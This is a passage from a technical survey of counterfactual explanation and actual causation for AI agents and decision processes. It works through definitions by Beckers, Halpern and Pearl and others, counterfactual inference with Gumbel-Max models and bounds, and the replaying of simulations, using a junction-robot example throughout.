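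Beckers therefore adds two lists to the explanation: a *witness* W, containing variables held at their actual values, and a set N, containing variables that nobody may interfere with. X = x rather than x′ is a counterfactual explanation if

- x together with W is strongly sufficient for the actual outcome along N, and
- x′ together with W is strongly sufficient for a different outcome along the same N.

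For this applicant, W is the initial deposit of 2,500, and N includes the savings. The full explanation is that the bank would have granted the loan if the applicant's income had been just over 85,000, with the deposit unchanged and the savings still depending on income in the same way.

The definition also works well for the robot with the green lamp, the parcel on the left and the closed door. Relative to W = {door closed}, the robot turns left because the lamp is green rather than red. With the door closed, a green lamp guarantees a left turn and a red lamp guarantees a right turn, wherever the parcel is. Including the door in the explanation turns a weak claim about one occasion into a strong claim limited to cases where the door is closed.

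Beckers proves that when the inputs don't affect one another, the three grades of sufficiency are equivalent, and holding the other inputs fixed has the same result as letting them respond. The lamp, the parcel and the door didn't affect one another. But suppose the door opens automatically whenever the lamp turns red. With a green lamp, a left parcel and a closed door, turning the lamp red while holding the door shut sends the robot right. If the door is free to respond, it opens, and the robot goes left as before.

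When an agent acts over time, its inputs usually affect one another, so the distinctions matter. However, Beckers's definitions require full knowledge of a deterministic causal model. He acknowledges that such models are hard to obtain and leaves the probabilistic case to later work.

### Two sufficient causes at once

If the inputs are again independent, no single change sends the robot right in the earlier case with a green lamp, a left parcel and an open door. The green lamp alone is enough to send it left, and so are the left parcel and the open door together. An analyst who tried only single changes might conclude that none of the three features affected the action.

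An outcome with more than one sufficient cause is *overdetermined*. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) discusses a standard example, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and one hit is enough to shatter it. If both rocks hit, the bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown. Neither throw therefore counts as a cause under a simple counterfactual test, even though the rocks shattered the bottle.

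Theories of *actual causation*, which are meant to identify the events that caused a particular outcome, have to deal with this problem. The best-known are by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. In Halpern's latest version, as Beckers presents it, a cause is a minimal set of variables X such that the outcome would have been different if X had changed while some witness set W kept its actual values. The overdetermined robot has two such sets, {lamp, parcel} and {lamp, door}, which match the two double changes that the method of Love and colleagues returns. Each feature is therefore part of a cause but not a cause by itself.

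The witness makes no difference in this case, but it does with the automatic door. When the lamp is green, the parcel is on the left and the door is closed, the robot goes left. Turning the lamp red opens the door, and the robot still goes left. But if W holds the door closed, as it actually was, turning the lamp red makes the robot go right. The green lamp therefore counts as an actual cause of the left turn, even though the robot would have gone left without it. This seems correct, because the parcel had no effect while the door was closed.

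Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, apply an earlier definition by Halpern and Pearl to agents that plan with a Markov decision process. It lets the witness take values that it did not actually have. As their algorithm tests it, a set of variables X with actual values x is a *weak cause* of an action if there are other values x′ for X, and values w for a witness set W, such that

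- changing X to x′ and W to w changes the action, and
- changing all or part of W to w, while X keeps the values x, does not change the action.

The second condition prevents a change that W produces alone from being attributed to X. A weak cause is an *actual cause* if no smaller part of it is a weak cause. "Weak" here means that the set may include unnecessary variables. It does not refer to the range over which the claim holds.

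For the overdetermined robot, the green lamp alone passes with the witness "door closed". With the door closed, the robot still goes left, but it goes right if the lamp is also turned red. The parcel's position and the open door each pass with the witness "lamp red". All three features are therefore actual causes. The set {lamp, parcel} is a cause in Halpern's latest version, but here it is only a weak cause because the lamp alone is enough.

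Beckers's definition of actual causation also makes each feature a cause. He counts a feature's value as a cause if it belongs to a minimal sufficient explanation and some other value would not have been sufficient in its place. In his example, a loan applicant has an income of 250,000 and savings of 125,000, either of which is enough for approval. No change in income would have led to a refusal. Still, an income of 250,000 rather than 200,000 is an actual cause, because 200,000 would not have been enough without the savings. This is useful to an applicant who is considering a lower-paid job and wants to spend the savings.

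The definitions suit different purposes. Someone who wants to make the robot go right needs the pairs, because changing the lamp alone will fail. A list of single causes is more useful to an investigator who wants to know which features could have played a part.

### Scoring causes with MeanRESP

There can be many actual causes, so Nashed and colleagues rank them. They begin with a standard measure of *responsibility*, 1/(1 + |W|), where |W| is the number of variables in the witness. A cause that needs no witness scores 1. In the overdetermined case, the lamp, the parcel and the door each need one witness variable, so each scores 1/2.

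Their algorithm, MeanRESP, also counts how often a cause works. For each candidate X, it goes through the witness sets and all their possible values, finds the share of trials that meet both conditions, and divides by 1 + |W|. One variant stops at the smallest size of witness set that works. Without the optional adjustment for the number of values X can take, this variant gives the following results for the overdetermined robot:

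| Candidate | Trials with one witness variable | Trials that succeed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 4 | 2 (parcel right; door closed) | 2/4 ÷ 2 = 1/4 |
| Parcel | 4 | 1 (lamp red) | 1/4 ÷ 2 = 1/8 |
| Door | 4 | 1 (lamp red) | 1/4 ÷ 2 = 1/8 |

The lamp scores twice as high as the others because it matters in two alternative situations rather than one. This fits the robot's rule, in which the lamp is enough by itself but the parcel and the door are enough only together.

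An explanation can have a high score and still be weak. When the door was closed from the start, turning the lamp red works without a witness, so this variant stops immediately and gives the lamp the top score of 1, even though opening the door would cancel the lamp's effect. Other variants continue through the larger witness sets, which takes the door into account. Nashed and colleagues see no principled reason to prefer one variant, although the choice affects the scores and can affect the ranking. MeanRESP can also use Halpern and Pearl's original definition of cause, which gives a positive score to some sets of variables that would not have one under the later definition. It does not support Halpern's latest definition.

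The framework can explain an action by several kinds of cause. To test features of the state, Nashed and colleagues keep the policy fixed and alter the features. To test rewards or transition probabilities, they write the planner's equations as a causal model, alter a reward or a probability, and solve for the policy again. This might show that a robot went left because of the reward for a delivery on the left. The second method requires an explicit planning model, which a trained neural network does not provide, although MeanRESP can still test the network's inputs. Neither method can explain why an action with random results led to a particular one.

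Exact calculation quickly becomes too slow, because the algorithm considers every subset of the variables as a candidate and, for each candidate, every subset of the remaining variables as a witness. For large problems, Nashed and colleagues sample the sets and their values.

### What an observer can know

A counterfactual may be true even if the person who needs it can't tell that it is. Finkbeiner and Siber study this with a simple hiring system. In each round, a recruiter picks a preferred job type and gender, an applicant applies with some job type and gender, and the applicant gets an offer if both match. They ask what the applicant can know after a rejection. In their logic, an agent *knows* something if it is true in every possible run of the system that looks the same to the agent so far.

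Their first requirement is Internal Counterfactual Explainability (ICE). In words, whenever there is no offer,

there are attributes α and β such that the applicant *knows* that applying with α and β could have brought an offer.

Weak Counterfactual Explainability (WCE) puts the same parts in a different order. Whenever there is no offer,

the applicant *knows* that there are attributes α and β such that applying with them could have brought an offer.

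Suppose a woman applies for an IT job when the recruiter wants a woman in sales. Had she applied for sales, she would have got an offer. If the recruiter's preference becomes visible afterwards, she knows that applying for sales would have worked, and ICE holds. If it stays hidden, the recruiter may, as far as she knows, have wanted a woman in accounting, in which case applying for sales would not have helped. She still knows that some application would have succeeded, so WCE holds but ICE fails. Finkbeiner and Siber prove that ICE is strictly stronger than WCE.

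A third requirement, General Counterfactual Explainability (GCE), also accepts explanations that cite the recruiter's choices. Suppose the applicant can't qualify for accounting but the recruiter wants an accountant. Nothing the applicant could have done would have helped, so ICE fails. If she can see the recruiter's preference, she still knows that a different preference would have got her an offer, so GCE holds. ICE is strictly stronger than GCE too, but here the difference is that GCE doesn't require the change to be under the applicant's control.

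All three are *hyperproperties*, requirements on the whole set of a system's possible runs, because a single run does not determine what an agent knows. Finkbeiner and Siber prove that an algorithm can decide, for any system with finitely many states, whether the system meets such a requirement. The algorithm checks whether a system always leaves its users with an explanation of the required kind, but does not assess any particular explanation.

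One principled way to choose the range of a strong explanation is to include everything an onlooker can't see, because the onlooker can know the explanation only if it holds whatever those unseen things are. Suppose the onlooker sees the green lamp and the parcel on the left, but not the door. "It would have gone right had the lamp been red" is true if the door was closed and false if it was open, so the onlooker does not know it. "It would have gone right had the lamp been red and the parcel on the right" is true either way, so the onlooker can know it.

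Halpern and Pearl had earlier defined explanation relative to a range in a similar way. *Structure-Based Causes and Explanations in the Independent Choice Logic* (2012) states their definition, in which X = x explains an event relative to a set C of contexts if four conditions hold: (1) the event occurs in every context in C; (2) X = x is a weak cause of the event in every context in C where X has the value x; (3) no smaller part of X = x meets the second condition; and (4) X has the value x in some contexts in C but not in all. If C is the five situations in which the junction robot goes left, "lamp green" meets all four conditions. "Parcel left" fails the second, because the parcel plays no part when the lamp is green and the door closed.

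*Causality Without Causal Models* states a version that also requires sufficiency, so setting X to x must produce the event in every situation the agent considers possible. It points out that the two requirements can conflict, because an explanation may need extra parts to guarantee the event in every situation, even though those parts are not needed as causes in all of them. Strong counterfactual explanations have the same problem. For the onlooker, moving the parcel to the right covers the case where the door is open. If the door was in fact closed, the parcel had no effect on what happened.

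### How the definitions differ

The definitions differ in two respects, what they hold fixed and what range of cases they cover:

| Definition | What stays fixed | Where the claim must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Weak validity (Amgoud and Cooper) | All other features | The observed input |
| Strong validity (Amgoud and Cooper) | Nothing | Every input with the new values |
| Weak sufficiency (Beckers) | Nothing, but nobody intervenes on other variables | Every context |
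| Strong sufficiency (Beckers) | Nothing, but nobody intervenes on N | Every context and every setting of the variables outside X and N |
| Direct sufficiency (Beckers) | Nothing | Every context and every setting of the other variables |
| Weak cause (Nashed and colleagues) | The context and all variables outside X and W | At least one setting of a witness W |
| WCE (Finkbeiner and Siber) | What the agent has observed | Every run that looks the same, perhaps with a different change in each |
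| ICE (Finkbeiner and Siber) | What the agent has observed | Every run that looks the same, with one change for all |

A result about "strong" explanations under one of these definitions may not hold under another. For example, a method that returns only minimal causes avoids what Nashed and colleagues call weakness, but its explanations may still fail as soon as the door opens.

### "Even if" explanations

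A *semifactual* describes a change that would not have altered the outcome, usually in the form "even if". *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic, 2024) proposed the first methods for generating them for reinforcement-learning agents. Let O(s) be the outcome of interest in state s, such as the agent's action. A state s′ gives a valid semifactual if O(s′) = O(s), whereas a counterfactual requires O(s′) ≠ O(s). In the overdetermined case, the robot would have gone left even if the lamp had been red.

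Most valid semifactuals are uninteresting. A rejected loan applicant learns something from "even if your income had been twice as high, the bank would still have refused", but nothing from the same statement about a lower income. Gajcin and colleagues therefore favour surprising changes and changes that could easily have altered the outcome. They also prefer changes that are close in time to the state being explained and consistent with how the agent usually acts.

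Because agents act over time, Gajcin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of semifactual. A *backward* semifactual changes the past, as in "even if it had rained more last month, the fruit would weigh the same today". A *forward* semifactual changes the future, as in "even if you water more from now on, the fruit will weigh the same". The change may be something the agent could have done, such as watering, or something beyond its control, such as rain. In their user study, they found only tentative evidence that semifactual explanations help people understand an agent.

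Semifactuals can state a strong explanation plainly. For example, the robot would have gone right had the lamp been red and the parcel on the right, *even if* the door had been open. The counterfactual part states the change, and the semifactual part extends it to another case. A semifactual can also show where a weak explanation stops holding. "Had the lamp been red, the robot would have gone right" is true when the door is closed, but an honest explanation would add that with the door open, the robot would have gone left even if the lamp had been red.

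### What a strong claim costs

To test a weak explanation of a deterministic policy, an analyst runs the policy once on the altered situation. Testing a strong explanation requires checking every combination of conditions in its range. Twenty conditions with two possible values each give 1,048,576 combinations, and a condition such as distance or speed has too many values to try them all. Amgoud and Cooper show that, for a classifier written as a logical formula with n yes-or-no features, checking weak validity takes time proportional to n, while checking strong validity is co-NP-complete, so every known method takes exponentially growing time in the worst case.

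A weak explanation is easier to check than a strong one only if it doesn't claim that its counterfactual is the *closest* one. Checking that claim is also co-NP-complete, because it requires showing that no closer input is a counterfactual.

When every feature has two values, the analyst can easily find an explanation with strong validity, if one exists, by reversing every feature at once. If the class changes, the full set of new values has strong validity, since only one input contains it. If the class stays the same, no set of new values has strong validity, as with the robot whose lamp was green, parcel on the right and door closed. Even when the full set has strong validity, it is close to useless as an explanation, because it amounts to saying that the agent would have acted differently had everything been different. A short explanation with strong validity is harder to find.

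Testing a random sample of situations takes less work than checking every one. If 300 situations drawn at random from the range all support the explanation, the analyst can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of the situations in that range. This is enough for many purposes, but it does not prove that the explanation holds in every situation, and the percentage depends on how the analyst drew the sample.

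The range must also be justified. Strong validity covers every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. If the door can never be open while the parcel is on the left, the one situation in which turning the lamp red fails never occurs, and it would be a mistake to reject the simple explanation because of it. A range can also be too narrow. An analyst who includes only situations with a closed door will find that the lamp explains the action every time, and a reader unaware of this restriction will expect too much of the explanation.

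A weak explanation may be enough for an inquiry into one incident, because the other conditions are on record. Prediction requires a stronger one, because those conditions can change. An operator who learns that the robot went left "because the lamp was green" may turn the lamp red the next day to send it right, but the robot will still go left if the parcel is on the left and someone has opened the door.

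## How can one say what would have happened when chance plays a part?

So far the junction robot has followed a fixed rule, and the questions have been about what it would have done. People also ask whether a different action would have turned out better, and the answer may depend on chance. Suppose the robot must deliver a parcel before a deadline, and it succeeds with probability 0.5 if it goes left and 0.8 if it goes right. In one run it went left and failed. Would it have succeeded in that same run if it had gone right?

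The failure is evidence about today's conditions, so the probability that the other route would have succeeded today may differ from 0.8, its success rate over runs in general. If the building was unusually crowded, for instance, the robot might have been late on either route.

### Infer, change, run forward

Pearl's procedure for computing counterfactuals takes such evidence into account. In a structural causal model of the delivery, let the only random input be U, the crowding in the building, which is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The robot succeeds on the left if U is below 0.5 and on the right if U is below 0.8, which reproduces the two success rates. Pearl calls the three steps abduction, action and prediction:

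1. Infer the random input from what happened. The robot failed on the left, so U was at least 0.5 and is equally likely to have been anywhere from 0.5 to 1.
2. Make the change. Replace "left" with "right", and keep what the first step established about U.
3. Run the model forward. Going right succeeds if U is below 0.8. That covers 0.3 of the remaining 0.5, so the probability is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

For a longer run, the analyst infers the random input at each time step from the recorded transition, then applies it to the state the altered run has reached at that step. At any step where the altered run is in the recorded state and the agent takes the recorded action, the result is certain to be the same as the recorded one.

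### Same success rates, different answers

The answer of 0.6 depends on assuming that crowding affects both routes alike. Suppose instead that the number of people is always the same, and U is the share of them in the left corridor. The robot succeeds on the left if U is below 0.5 and on the right if U is at least 0.2. The success rates are still 0.5 and 0.8. But a failure on the left now means that U was at least 0.5, so the robot would certainly have succeeded on the right.

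A third possibility is that the two routes have independent random inputs. The failure on the left then carries no information about the right, and the answer is 0.8 after all.

| What the routes share | Chance that right would have succeeded, after a failure on the left | The same, after a success on the left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding that hinders both | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
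| People who are in one corridor or the other | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

If going left failed, the probability that going right would have succeeded must be between 0.6 and 1. In 100 typical runs, going left would fail in 50 and going right in 20. Going right would therefore fail in at most 20 of the 50 runs where going left fails, and succeed in at least 30. It would succeed in all 50 if its 20 failures all fell in runs where going left succeeds.

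Recording more runs does not narrow this range, because the robot takes only one route in each run. The counterfactual probability is therefore not *identifiable*, meaning that the available data and stated assumptions do not determine it uniquely.

With more than two outcomes, the models can contradict each other outright. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four possible next states. Their probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the actual action, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the alternative. A simulation can divide the line from 0 to 1 into a segment for each state, with length equal to the state's probability, and choose the state whose segment contains a random number. Suppose the agent reached state 2. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the alternative action would certainly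 have led to state 3, but if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it would certainly have led to state 4.

### The Gumbel-Max model

To get a single answer, an analyst has to add an assumption about how the random inputs work. Oberst and Sontag propose *counterfactual stability*. Suppose outcome i occurred, and the alternative action would change its probability from pᵢ to pᵢ′. The condition is that another outcome j cannot replace i if

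pᵢ′/pᵢ ≥ pⱼ′/pⱼ.

The outcome can change to j only if the alternative action raises the probability of j relative to that of the actual outcome. In the four-state example, the probability of the actual outcome, state 2, stays the same. State 3 cannot replace it because the probability of state 3 falls, but state 4 can because its probability rises.

For the robot, switching from left to right multiplies the probability of success by 1.6 and that of failure by 0.4. Stability therefore implies that every run that succeeds on the left would also have succeeded on the right. In 100 runs, these account for 50 of the right's 80 successes. The other 30 must come from the 50 runs that fail on the left, so a run that failed on the left would have succeeded on the right with probability 30/50, or 0.6. Oberst and Sontag prove in general that, with two actions and two outcomes, stability implies this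 one-way pattern, known as *monotonicity*.

With more outcomes, stability may still leave several answers open, so they also propose a specific model that satisfies it. In the *Gumbel-Max* model, each possible next state j gets a score,

log P(j | s, a) + gⱼ,

and the state with the highest score occurs. The gⱼ are independent random numbers from the standard Gumbel distribution, computed as −log(−log u) from a u that is uniform between 0 and 1. This rule produces each state with exactly the right probability. For the counterfactual, the analyst keeps the g's and changes only the probabilities. Since the g's are unknown, one simple method is to draw many sets, discard those that do not reproduce the recorded outcome, and see what the remaining sets produce under the other action.

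For the robot, let D be the g for success minus the g for failure. Going left succeeds if D is above 0, and going right succeeds if D is above log(0.2/0.8), about −1.39. D is below 0 with probability 0.5 and below −1.39 with probability 0.2. Given that going left failed, going right would have succeeded with probability (0.5 − 0.2)/0.5 = 0.6.

The assumption can have a large effect. If the robot had gone right and failed, the success rates alone would be consistent with any probability from 0 to 1 that the left would have succeeded. The Gumbel-Max model gives 0, which is reasonable if crowding hinders both routes but wrong if the people were all in the right corridor. Oberst and Sontag stress that no data can distinguish their mechanism from others with the same probabilities.

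They intended the method for debugging. In a simulator of sepsis, they drew 1,000 patient histories under a good treatment policy, then hid two variables, glucose and diabetes, and trained a new policy on the rest. Standard estimates rated the new policy above the original, although it was worse, and the average over counterfactual histories was similarly optimistic. The individual histories were more useful. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model wrongly predicted a quick recovery, but a doctor with the full chart could have spotted the mistake in treatment.

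### Bounds instead of a chosen model

An alternative is to report the whole range of answers. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, derive formulas for it. Let p be the probability of the outcome that occurred under the actual action, and q the probability of the outcome in question under the alternative. With no further assumptions, the counterfactual probability lies between

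max(0, (q − (1 − p))/p) and min(1, q/p).

For the robot, p is 0.5 and q is 0.8, so the range is 0.6 to 1. If failure on the left had been almost certain, with p = 0.95, the range would have been 0.79 to 0.84. If failure had been unlikely, with p = 0.1, it would have been 0 to 1. What-if questions are therefore hardest to answer about unlikely events, which are often the ones people ask about.

Earlier methods found such bounds by searching over all possible causal models. Each value of the random input corresponds to a table listing where every action in every state would lead. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 10⁴⁰ such tables. The formulas avoid this search, and Lally and colleagues found them 4 to 251 times faster than sampling from the Gumbel-Max model.

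Wide ranges build up over many steps, so Lally and colleagues narrow them with two assumptions, stability and *counterfactual monotonicity*, which is different from the monotonicity above. Counterfactual monotonicity requires that an outcome that occurred is no less likely in the counterfactual than it normally is, and that an outcome that could have occurred but didn't is no more likely. The Gumbel-Max model can violate the second requirement. In one of their examples, the actual action could have led to a certain state but didn't. That state normally has a probability of 0.6 under the alternative action, but the Gumbel-Max model raises it to 0.65.

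With both assumptions, their formulas put the robot's chance between 0.6 and 0.8. The upper limit comes from monotonicity, since success was possible on the left and did not happen. They impose stability only on the transition that occurred, so the range does not shrink to 0.6. The argument that gave exactly 0.6 also used what would have followed a success on the left. The new limit of 0.8 excludes the model with people in one corridor or the other, so anyone who adopts this limit needs a reason to think the building does not work that way.

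In the experiments, the width of the bounds depended more on the randomness of the environment than on the assumptions. In a fairly predictable grid world, the average width was 0.10 without the assumptions and 0.08 with them. In a more random version, the average widths were 0.65 and 0.55, respectively.

Lally and colleagues also searched for policies that do best in the worst case the bounds allow. In Frozen Lake, a standard task about crossing slippery ice, these policies had an average worst-case value of 37.3, compared with 2.6 for policies based on the Gumbel-Max model. Some advantage was expected because their policies were optimised for the worst case. On average over the possible models, the Gumbel-Max policy sometimes did better, as in one sepsis case that had ended in catastrophe.

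They also checked that their bounds, averaged over recorded runs, contained the true average return of a new policy. The Gumbel-Max estimate passed a similar check. Passing such a check is weak evidence for a causal model, because all three models in the table above average 0.8 (last column) even though they differ on every individual run.

These methods assume that the transition probabilities are known. A follow-up by Lally and colleagues, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, estimates the probabilities from data and widens the bounds to allow for sampling error. In the predictable grid world, a good policy had a true value of 333. The average bounds on its counterfactual value were 183 to 398 with 10,000 recorded runs and 241 to 389 with a million. With the exact probabilities, the bounds were still 249 to 387. This remaining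 gap comes from not knowing the causal model, so more runs would not close it.

### Changing at most k actions

When a run of many steps has ended badly, it helps to know which few actions, if changed, would have made a difference. In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez search for the best alternative with at most k changed actions. To do this, they use the Gumbel-Max model to turn the ordinary transition probabilities into counterfactual ones, P̃, for each time step.

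They then work backwards from the end of the run. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest expected reward over the last r steps, starting in state s with c changes still allowed. It is the larger of two values:

- keep the recorded action a: R(s, a) + Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) · h(s′, r − 1, c)
- take the best other action a′: R(s, a′) + Σ P̃(s′ | s, a′) · h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

The sums run over the possible next states s′. Only the second option uses up a change.

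Suppose the robot passes two junctions and gets a reward of 1 for each one it clears on time. It went left and failed at both. At the first junction, going right would have succeeded with a counterfactual probability of 0.6, as before. At the second, going right normally succeeds with probability 0.9, so the counterfactual probability is (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.8. With one change allowed, the calculation starts at the second junction, where a change adds 0.8 to the expected reward. At the first, the robot can either use its change to gain 0.6 or save it to gain 0.8 later. The best single change is therefore to go right at the second junction.

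This method, called *dynamic programming*, works backwards from the last step. Its computation grows in proportion to n²mTk, for n states, m actions and T steps, whereas the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with T. The result is a policy rather than a fixed list of actions, because the best later change can depend on how the altered run develops.

Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to 73 patients who had 10 or more weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The state was the severity of the patient's symptoms on a five-level scale, the action was the choice of one of 11 themes for the session, and the reward was higher when symptoms were milder. Changing the themes of up to three sessions gave an expected improvement of more than 3% for only a fifth of the patients. The researchers took this to suggest that most therapists had chosen nearly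 the best themes.

For one patient, the expected improvement was 9.5%. The suggested changes fell mainly at steps 10, 13 and 16. At step 10, the patient began to get worse after a partial recovery. The changes mostly replaced work on restructuring thoughts with *behavioural activation*, which aims to get patients active again. A clinical psychology researcher from the original trial found this sensible, because restructuring thoughts is very hard for someone with severe symptoms.

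Her opinion supports the recommendation in general, but it cannot confirm what would have happened to this patient. The transition probabilities also came from at most 1,460 sessions spread over 55 combinations of severity and theme. If therapists chose themes for reasons that the severity level does not capture, the estimates may be biased.

An improvement found this way does not show that anyone made a mistake. Tsirtsis and colleagues point out that even the best policy can produce actions that look poor in hindsight. For example, a robot that goes right and fails has still chosen the action with the better expected outcome.

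The choice of causal model also affects how many changes seem necessary. In their follow-up, Lally and colleagues found that the Gumbel-Max model often underestimated the number of changes needed to guarantee a given expected reward. They also applied their own method to a grid-world run that had ended in a fire. One change was enough to avoid the fire in most counterfactual runs, and with two changes, more than 60% of the runs reached the goal.

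### Causes when several agents act

When several agents contribute to an outcome, changing one agent's action can change what the others do. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies actual causation in this setting. Each agent has its own observations and chooses its actions based on an *information state*, which contains everything its policy takes into account.

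Two stories show where existing definitions go wrong. In one, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and does so whenever it is not already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, does nothing at the second, and the victim dies. Without the first poisoning, the assassin would have used the second chance. A simple counterfactual test therefore gives the poisoning at the first chance and the *absence* of poisoning at the second as a joint cause, which is strange.

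In the other story, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under Halpern's latest definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of death, because putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the poison had stayed there. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard had no influence on the outcome.

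Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore divide the changed actions into a cause A and a *contingency* W, the background against which A matters. A is an actual cause of an event under W if

- changing the actions in A and W together would have prevented the event, and changing only some of them could not have;
- for each action in A, the agent would have had the same information state as it actually had; and
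- for each action in W, the agent would have had a different information state.

In the first story, the early poisoning is the cause and the later inaction is part of the contingency, since the assassin would have found the water clean. In the second, only the assassin's action is a cause. Changing it alone would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard need not be considered.

They compared the definitions on a card game between two teams of two, using 250 games that their agents had failed to win. When each player had six cards, the agents made 12 moves per game. In half of those games, Halpern's definition counted at least two moves as part of a cause when, by their criterion, those moves belonged in the contingency. The simple counterfactual test did so for at least three. Correcting this changed the two agents' responsibility scores by a combined 50% to 112% in the most affected games,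 depending on how they computed the scores. These figures show that the definitions often identify different causes. Whether the older ones are mistaken depends on whether one shares the intuitions about the poison stories.

All of this assumes that the analyst knows the agents' policies and the values of the random inputs. If the random inputs are unknown, the analyst can only give a probability that an action was a cause. For the delivery robot, the probability that going left was necessary for the failure is between 0.6 and 1, as before.

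### Replaying a simulation with the same seed

In a simulator, an analyst can change one action and keep the same random seed, so there is no need to infer the random inputs. The seed is the starting number for a *pseudorandom generator*, an algorithm that turns it into a fixed sequence of numbers that look random.

However, the same seed guarantees only the same sequence of numbers, and the altered run may use them for different events. Suppose the sequence begins 0.7, 0.3, 0.9. In the original run, the robot goes left and gets through if the first number is below 0.5, so it fails. Someone later steps into its path if the second number is below 0.5, so someone does. Now the analyst sends the robot right, where it gets through if the first number is below 0.8, so it succeeds. But the right-hand route has a ramp, and the program uses the second number to determine whether the wheels slip on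 it. The program then uses the third number, 0.9, for the person, who no longer appears. The replay makes the person's absence look like an effect of going right, even though the robot's route had no influence on the person's behaviour.

Researchers who simulate epidemics have described the same problem. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) gives the example of testing a vaccine by running a simulation with and without it. The run with the vaccine uses an extra random number for each vaccinated person to decide whether the vaccine works, which shifts every later number. Two runs with the same seed can therefore be only weakly related, as *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) notes.

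The remedy is to tie each random number to an event instead of its place in a sequence. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* proposes event-keyed hashing, in which the program computes each number from a label for the event, such as "person in corridor, step 12". Adding an event then doesn't change the numbers for the other events.

The programmer still has to decide which events count as the same. If "robot passes junction" is a single event, with one random number for both routes, the replay agrees with the crowding model, and going right would have succeeded in 60% of many failed runs. If "passes on the left" and "passes on the right" are separate events, the figure is 80%. Both programs have the same success rates and reproduce the original run, so an analyst who relies on a replay should find out how the simulator assigns its random numbers.

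### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid has long argued that statistics should avoid counterfactuals. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (2000), he points out that nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise or test the assumptions made about it, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. For the delivery robot, the answer could be 0.6 or 1, and no experiment on the real robot's success rates would show which is correct.

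In the interview *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid distinguishes counterfactuals from hypotheticals. "How likely is the robot to succeed if it goes right?" is a hypothetical, and future runs can test the answer. That answer is enough for choosing a route tomorrow. Counterfactuals matter to someone who wants to explain today's failure or assign blame for it.

Pearl's side of the debate holds that the random inputs stand for real details we don't know, such as where people were walking. On this view, the counterfactual has a true answer, and better measurements would bring us closer to it. In the robot example, cameras in both corridors could well be enough to find it.

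Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, argues that the details needed to remove randomness from a model do not always exist, even in a deterministic world. Suppose a basic variable with the values 1, 2 and 3 completely determines an outcome, but the model records only whether the value is 1. When it isn't, the outcome looks random. To remove the randomness, the model would need another variable that separates 2 from 3. But that variable would have nothing to describe when the value is 1, and Beckers requires every combination of values to describe a real possibility. One could choose better variables from the start, but he replies that there is no agreed rule for choosing them.

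He still thinks that counterfactuals make sense in such cases. If a model already includes every real cause, nothing else can link the outcomes of different actions, so he treats them as independent. For the robot, this gives 0.8 if the model is complete. If crowding affects both routes and the model leaves it out, that answer does not apply.

Replaying a seed partly answers Dawid's objection, because the analyst can run the program both ways from the same starting point and anyone can observe the counterfactual outcome. If the agent exists only in the simulator, as in a video game, the program is its environment, so the replay shows what would have happened there. But if the simulator represents a real building, the result depends on how the programmer assigned the random numbers, and data from the building may not be enough to check that assignment.

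Beckers's position limits even the first kind of claim. In his view, pseudorandom generators are usually just an implementation detail of a probabilistic model, and an analysis should ignore them. He would say that the robot had an 80% chance of succeeding on the right, whatever a replay with the same seed shows. That replay is useful to someone looking for a bug in the program, but someone who wants to understand the situation the program represents would do better to repeat the altered run with many seeds and report how often it succeeds.

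The objection applies less to questions about the agent's own choices, because the analyst can read the action, or the probability of each action, directly from the policy. The analyst can say "With a red lamp, it would have gone right with probability 0.9" without assuming anything about shared random inputs, but needs such an assumption to say "In this very run, it would have gone right."

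## How can kinds of explanation be ranked by what they allow one to claim?

A claim about a single run can need more evidence than a claim about a policy. If explanations were ranked by the evidence they need, experimenters could see how much a given result allows them to claim.

One published ranking for agents uses a different criterion. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, order explanations by how much intention they attribute to the agent, a scheme adapted from the study of animal behaviour. The examples here are invented:

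| Level | What the explanation covers | Why did the robot go left? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-order (reaction) | How the agent's input led to its action | The lamp was green. |
| First-order (disposition) | Its current goal and the internal state behind it | It was heading for the depot. |
| Second-order (social) | What it predicts that others intend | It predicted that someone would come from the right. |
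| Nth-order (cultural) | What it believes others expect of it | People expect robots to keep left. |
| Meta | How it produced the explanation | It compared several routes and reported the main difference. |

They find that most research on explaining AI is at the zero-order level. In conversation, they would have an agent start with the Nth-order explanation and work down until the user is satisfied. But if the question is mistaken, as when someone asks "Why didn't you catch the ball?" and the agent never noticed a ball, the agent should go straight to the zero-order explanation.

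This ranking is based on what each kind of explanation allows one to claim, not on the strength of the evidence. "People expect robots to keep left" has the same place in the table whether it comes from careful experiments or from a guess. Pearl's work on causation is the usual starting point for a ranking by evidence.
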